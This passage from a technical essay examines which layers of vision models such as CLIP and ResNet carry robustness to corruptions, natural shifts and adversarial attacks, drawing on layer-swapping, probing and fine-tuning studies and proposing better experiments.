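| DeYO | Normalization layers | 57.9 | 35.0 |
| TPS | Class vectors | 63.0 | 27.4 |

Adapting the normalization layers gained up to 9.5 points on corrupted images but less than one point on natural shifts. Adjusting the class vectors helped more on natural shifts than on corrupted images. The researchers think this is because noise and blur disturb simple statistics of the image, which normalization can recalibrate, whereas sketches and renditions change more abstract features.

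This supports the idea that different shifts need different repairs. It is weak evidence about depth, because CLIP has normalization layers throughout the encoder. The choice of layers also isn't all that matters, since DeYO beats Tent by 8 points while adapting the same kind of layer. DeYO gets more out of the test images by selecting the more reliable ones and using evidence from local patches.

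*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) updates the normalization of a ResNet-26 only up to a chosen layer, and varies that layer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, stopping somewhere between layers 8 and 15 was much better than no adaptation and, when the mix of classes changed, much better than adapting the whole network. Later layers respond more to which classes are present, so adapting them to a batch full of cats may distort them for other animals.

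### Which layers change

None of these experiments shows where a network changes when all its layers can change. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) measures this for ordinary fine-tuning. It tracks how widely each layer spreads its attention over the image, using 80 runs of CLIP ViT-B/32 on satellite images and pet photographs.

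Full fine-tuning on pets at the highest learning rate narrowed the model's attention, lowering its entropy in the last of the 12 layers by 20.3%, compared with 11.5% for LoRA. The largest falls were in the later layers. In the settings with the best accuracy on pets, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 60.2% for the original model to 5.0% after full fine-tuning and 51.9% after LoRA. Runs with broader attention generally kept more zero-shot accuracy. Xia uses the narrowing to describe the damage and does not claim that it is the cause.

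Adversarial training, by contrast, seems to change the early layers. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used centered kernel alignment to compare the layer outputs of standard CLIP with those of FARE and TeCoA, two versions that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The first block of the robust models resembled no layer of the original. The original's early blocks were most similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust models. The robust models apparently detect edges and textures in these later blocks and use their first block for something else.

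The contrast with pets suggests that which layers change most depends on what the model is learning. The comparison is only approximate, because one study measures the spread of attention and the other measures the similarity of outputs. A layer's output can also change just because its input has changed.

Researchers have also measured which layers contain information that is useful under shift. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) froze 15 vision models and trained simple linear classifiers, or probes, on the outputs of their internal parts. They ran nearly 90,000 such tests. In one experiment, they trained the probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruptions became more severe, the best depth for a probe moved earlier in the network, and its advantage over the final output,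 the usual choice, grew.

This advantage varied by model. On images with speckle noise, the best location beat the final output by 3.5 points in a supervised vision transformer and 4.4 points in AIMv2, but by only 0.5 points in DINOv3, a model with far more pretraining. The researchers found the best locations using test accuracy, so these gains are upper limits. Across all datasets, the final layer was still the best location more often than any other.

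When the new data differed a lot from the pretraining data, linear probes were most accurate on the middle layers of the pretrained model. After fine-tuning, probe accuracy rose steadily toward the last layers. An accurate probe shows that a linear classifier can identify the classes from that layer's features, but it doesn't show that the network uses this information. Odonnat and colleagues call their findings observational.

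### Replacing layers in adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

Copying layers from a robust model into a fragile one is a more direct test. Nie and colleagues started with standard CLIP and replaced its parts with those of FARE, one after another from the input end. After each replacement, they measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, limited here to changing each pixel value by at most 4/255.

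On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, standard CLIP classified none of the attacked images correctly. Replacing only the embedding layer raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also replacing the first block's attention module raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. The pattern was similar with TeCoA and on four other datasets of common objects.

On flowers, dishes and cars, replacing the middle and deep layers lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the robust models had trained against attacks only on ImageNet. Leaving the deeper layers unchanged was better for robustness that carries over to other tasks.

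They explain the embedding layer's effect as low-pass filtering. A low-pass filter keeps an image's smooth, low-frequency patterns and weakens its fine, high-frequency grain. Suppose every pixel in a row has the value 100, and an attack alternately adds and subtracts 4 along the row. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour gives 100 again. If the attack instead adds 4 to every pixel, the average is 104, so the filter doesn't remove the change.

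CLIP's embedding layer computes weighted sums of the pixels in each patch, so its weights can act as a filter. Nie and colleagues compared the strength of each frequency in the two models' weights,

ΔS = |F(W_FARE)| − |F(W_CLIP)|

where F is the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into frequencies. The difference was positive for low frequencies and around zero or negative for high ones.

The output of the robust model's first attention module barely depended on the image. Its outputs for a random picture and a plain white one had a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. A module with a nearly constant output can't pass much of an attack on to later layers.

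Nie and colleagues tested this explanation by imitating both effects in standard CLIP without changing its weights. They put a Gaussian low-pass filter in front of the network and replaced the output of the first attention module with a fixed pattern. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Added to standard CLIP | Caltech256 | Food101 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | 57.5 | 30.3 | 16.8 |
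| Fixed pattern | 44.2 | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| Both | 82.5 | 71.3 | 36.7 |

On Caltech256, the filter did about as well as the robust embedding layer, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. This result is stronger evidence than the frequency map alone because it shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect.

How much the results prove depends on how the attacks were made. AutoAttack should search for new pixel changes against each combination of layers, since changes designed for standard CLIP may fail on a modified network even if that network isn't robust. The robust models lost suspiciously little accuracy under attack. FARE's average over 16 datasets fell only from 56.2% to 52.8%, whereas an adversarially trained ResNet-18 described below fell from 81.5% to 53.6% on CIFAR-10, though that attack allowed pixel changes twice as large. If Nie and colleagues reused attacks, the results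 would show that the early layers protect against reused attacks, but a new attack concentrated in the low frequencies might still succeed.

### Layers that must stay unchanged

Nie and colleagues' experiment shows that the deeper robust layers are unnecessary on Caltech256, because the model keeps most of its robustness when standard layers replace them. It doesn't show whether the early robust layers are necessary. Testing that would require restoring the standard early layers and keeping the robust deeper ones.

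*The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) does something similar for ordinary accuracy. It resets a trained ResNet-18 one layer at a time to that layer's weights from earlier in training. Resetting most layers makes little difference, but a few are critical. The same test would work for robustness, with each layer reset to its weights from before robust training.

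Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, measured in another way how much robustness depends on each layer. They took a ResNet-18 trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 and, one layer at a time, made the most harmful change that was at most a tenth the size of the layer's weights. Changing a convolution in the last of the four blocks lowered accuracy on attacked images by 53.0 points, to almost zero, while changing one in the second block lowered it by only 2.9 points.

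The most sensitive layer is thus near the output, whereas copying layers near the input was enough to protect CLIP. These results come from different networks, but both could hold in the same one, because a late layer that turns features into classes can ruin the predictions however well the early layers filter the image. The worst change to that late layer might also lower accuracy on clean images just as much, in which case its sensitivity would have little to do with robustness.

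A worst-case change to the weights also does much more harm than ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned different layers of the robust network on clean images to regain some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. They then interpolated between the original and fine-tuned weights of the least sensitive layer, and chose the α that gave the highest clean accuracy while lowering accuracy under attack by at most 0.1 points.

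| Layers fine-tuned | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 73.56 | 53.63 |
| All | 83.56 | 75.48 | 52.66 |
| Last layer | 83.35 | 75.16 | 52.75 |
| Most sensitive layer | 83.36 | 75.42 | 52.48 |
| Least sensitive layer | 83.44 | 75.69 | 53.65 |

Fine-tuning the most sensitive layer reduced accuracy under attack by 1.15 points instead of 53. Protecting that layer still helped, since only the version that changed the least sensitive layer kept all its robustness. But fine-tuning the two least sensitive layers together reduced accuracy under attack to 52.47%. Layers that are unimportant individually can matter in combination, so testing each layer separately can fail to show where a network's robustness comes from.

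### Does a successful repair show where robustness resides?

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues created a fault in a known location by adding noise to the weights of one part of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained one part of the network to repair the damage. The columns show where they added the noise, and the rows show what they trained.

| Trained part | Noise in first block | Second block | Third block | Last layer |
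|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |

In the first three columns, training the damaged block clearly worked best. But when the last layer was damaged, training the third block worked just as well as training the last layer. The third block feeds directly into the last layer, so it can adjust its output to suit the noisy weights. If the location of the damage had been unknown, these results couldn't have identified it.

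A successful repair to the first block shows that the block is a good place to intervene, but the robustness of a model trained to be robust in all its layers might still reside elsewhere. Nie and colleagues' Gaussian filter is an even clearer case, because it protects CLIP without being part of any layer. It sits in front of the network, where neither CLIP's weakness nor its robustness resides.

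Which layers matter may also depend on the kind of robustness. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, interpolating one layer raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 2.1 points but didn't change accuracy under attack, so robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks are at least partly separate. They also note that adversarial training leaves models especially vulnerable to fog and to changes in contrast and brightness. Low-pass filtering would explain this, because it preserves the smooth parts of an image, which these corruptions alter. A CLIP model with robust early layers might therefore handle the noise in ImageNet-C well and the fog badly. Nie and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens, because they tested attacks and not ImageNet-C.

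There may be no single layer that carries robustness to natural shifts. The best block for CLIP differed between hospital scans and satellite images, and the best layer for 1-LI differed between house numbers and driving scenes. A whole layer may also be the wrong unit to consider, since deleting the weak directions across all layers of an update lowered accuracy under natural shift in the MonoSoup experiments.

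A better experiment would combine parts of the original and robust models in both directions. Here are invented accuracies under attack for a network with two blocks, in three cases:

| Early block | Late block | Either block protects | Only the early block protects | Protection needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Robust | Original | 58 | 58 | 20 |
| Original | Robust | 56 | 8 | 15 |
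| Robust | Robust | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Nie and colleagues replaced layers only from the input end, which leaves out the third row. Without that row, "either block protects" looks almost the same as "only the early block protects". Only the second case would justify saying that robustness resides in the early block.

The third row is hard to interpret because the swapped parts may be incompatible. In the robust CLIP models, blocks after the first seem to have taken over the detection of edges and textures. Behind a standard first block, they would receive input unlike any in their training, which alone could lower accuracy. Testing each combination on clean images would help check for this. If accuracy is low there too, low accuracy under attack isn't evidence about robustness specifically. Repeating the swaps with a copy fine-tuned for the same time on ordinary images would show how much swapping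 by itself lowers accuracy.

Interpolation could make these swaps gradual. A block would move from its original weights to its robust ones in small steps of α, first with all the other blocks fixed at their original weights and then with them fixed at their robust ones. A sudden drop in clean accuracy partway would point to a mismatch between the block and the others. Each step would require recomputing the attacks and measuring accuracy on ImageNet-C and the natural shifts with the same models. Running the procedure on one model trained against attacks and another trained on corrupted images would show whether the two kinds of robustness depend on the same layers.
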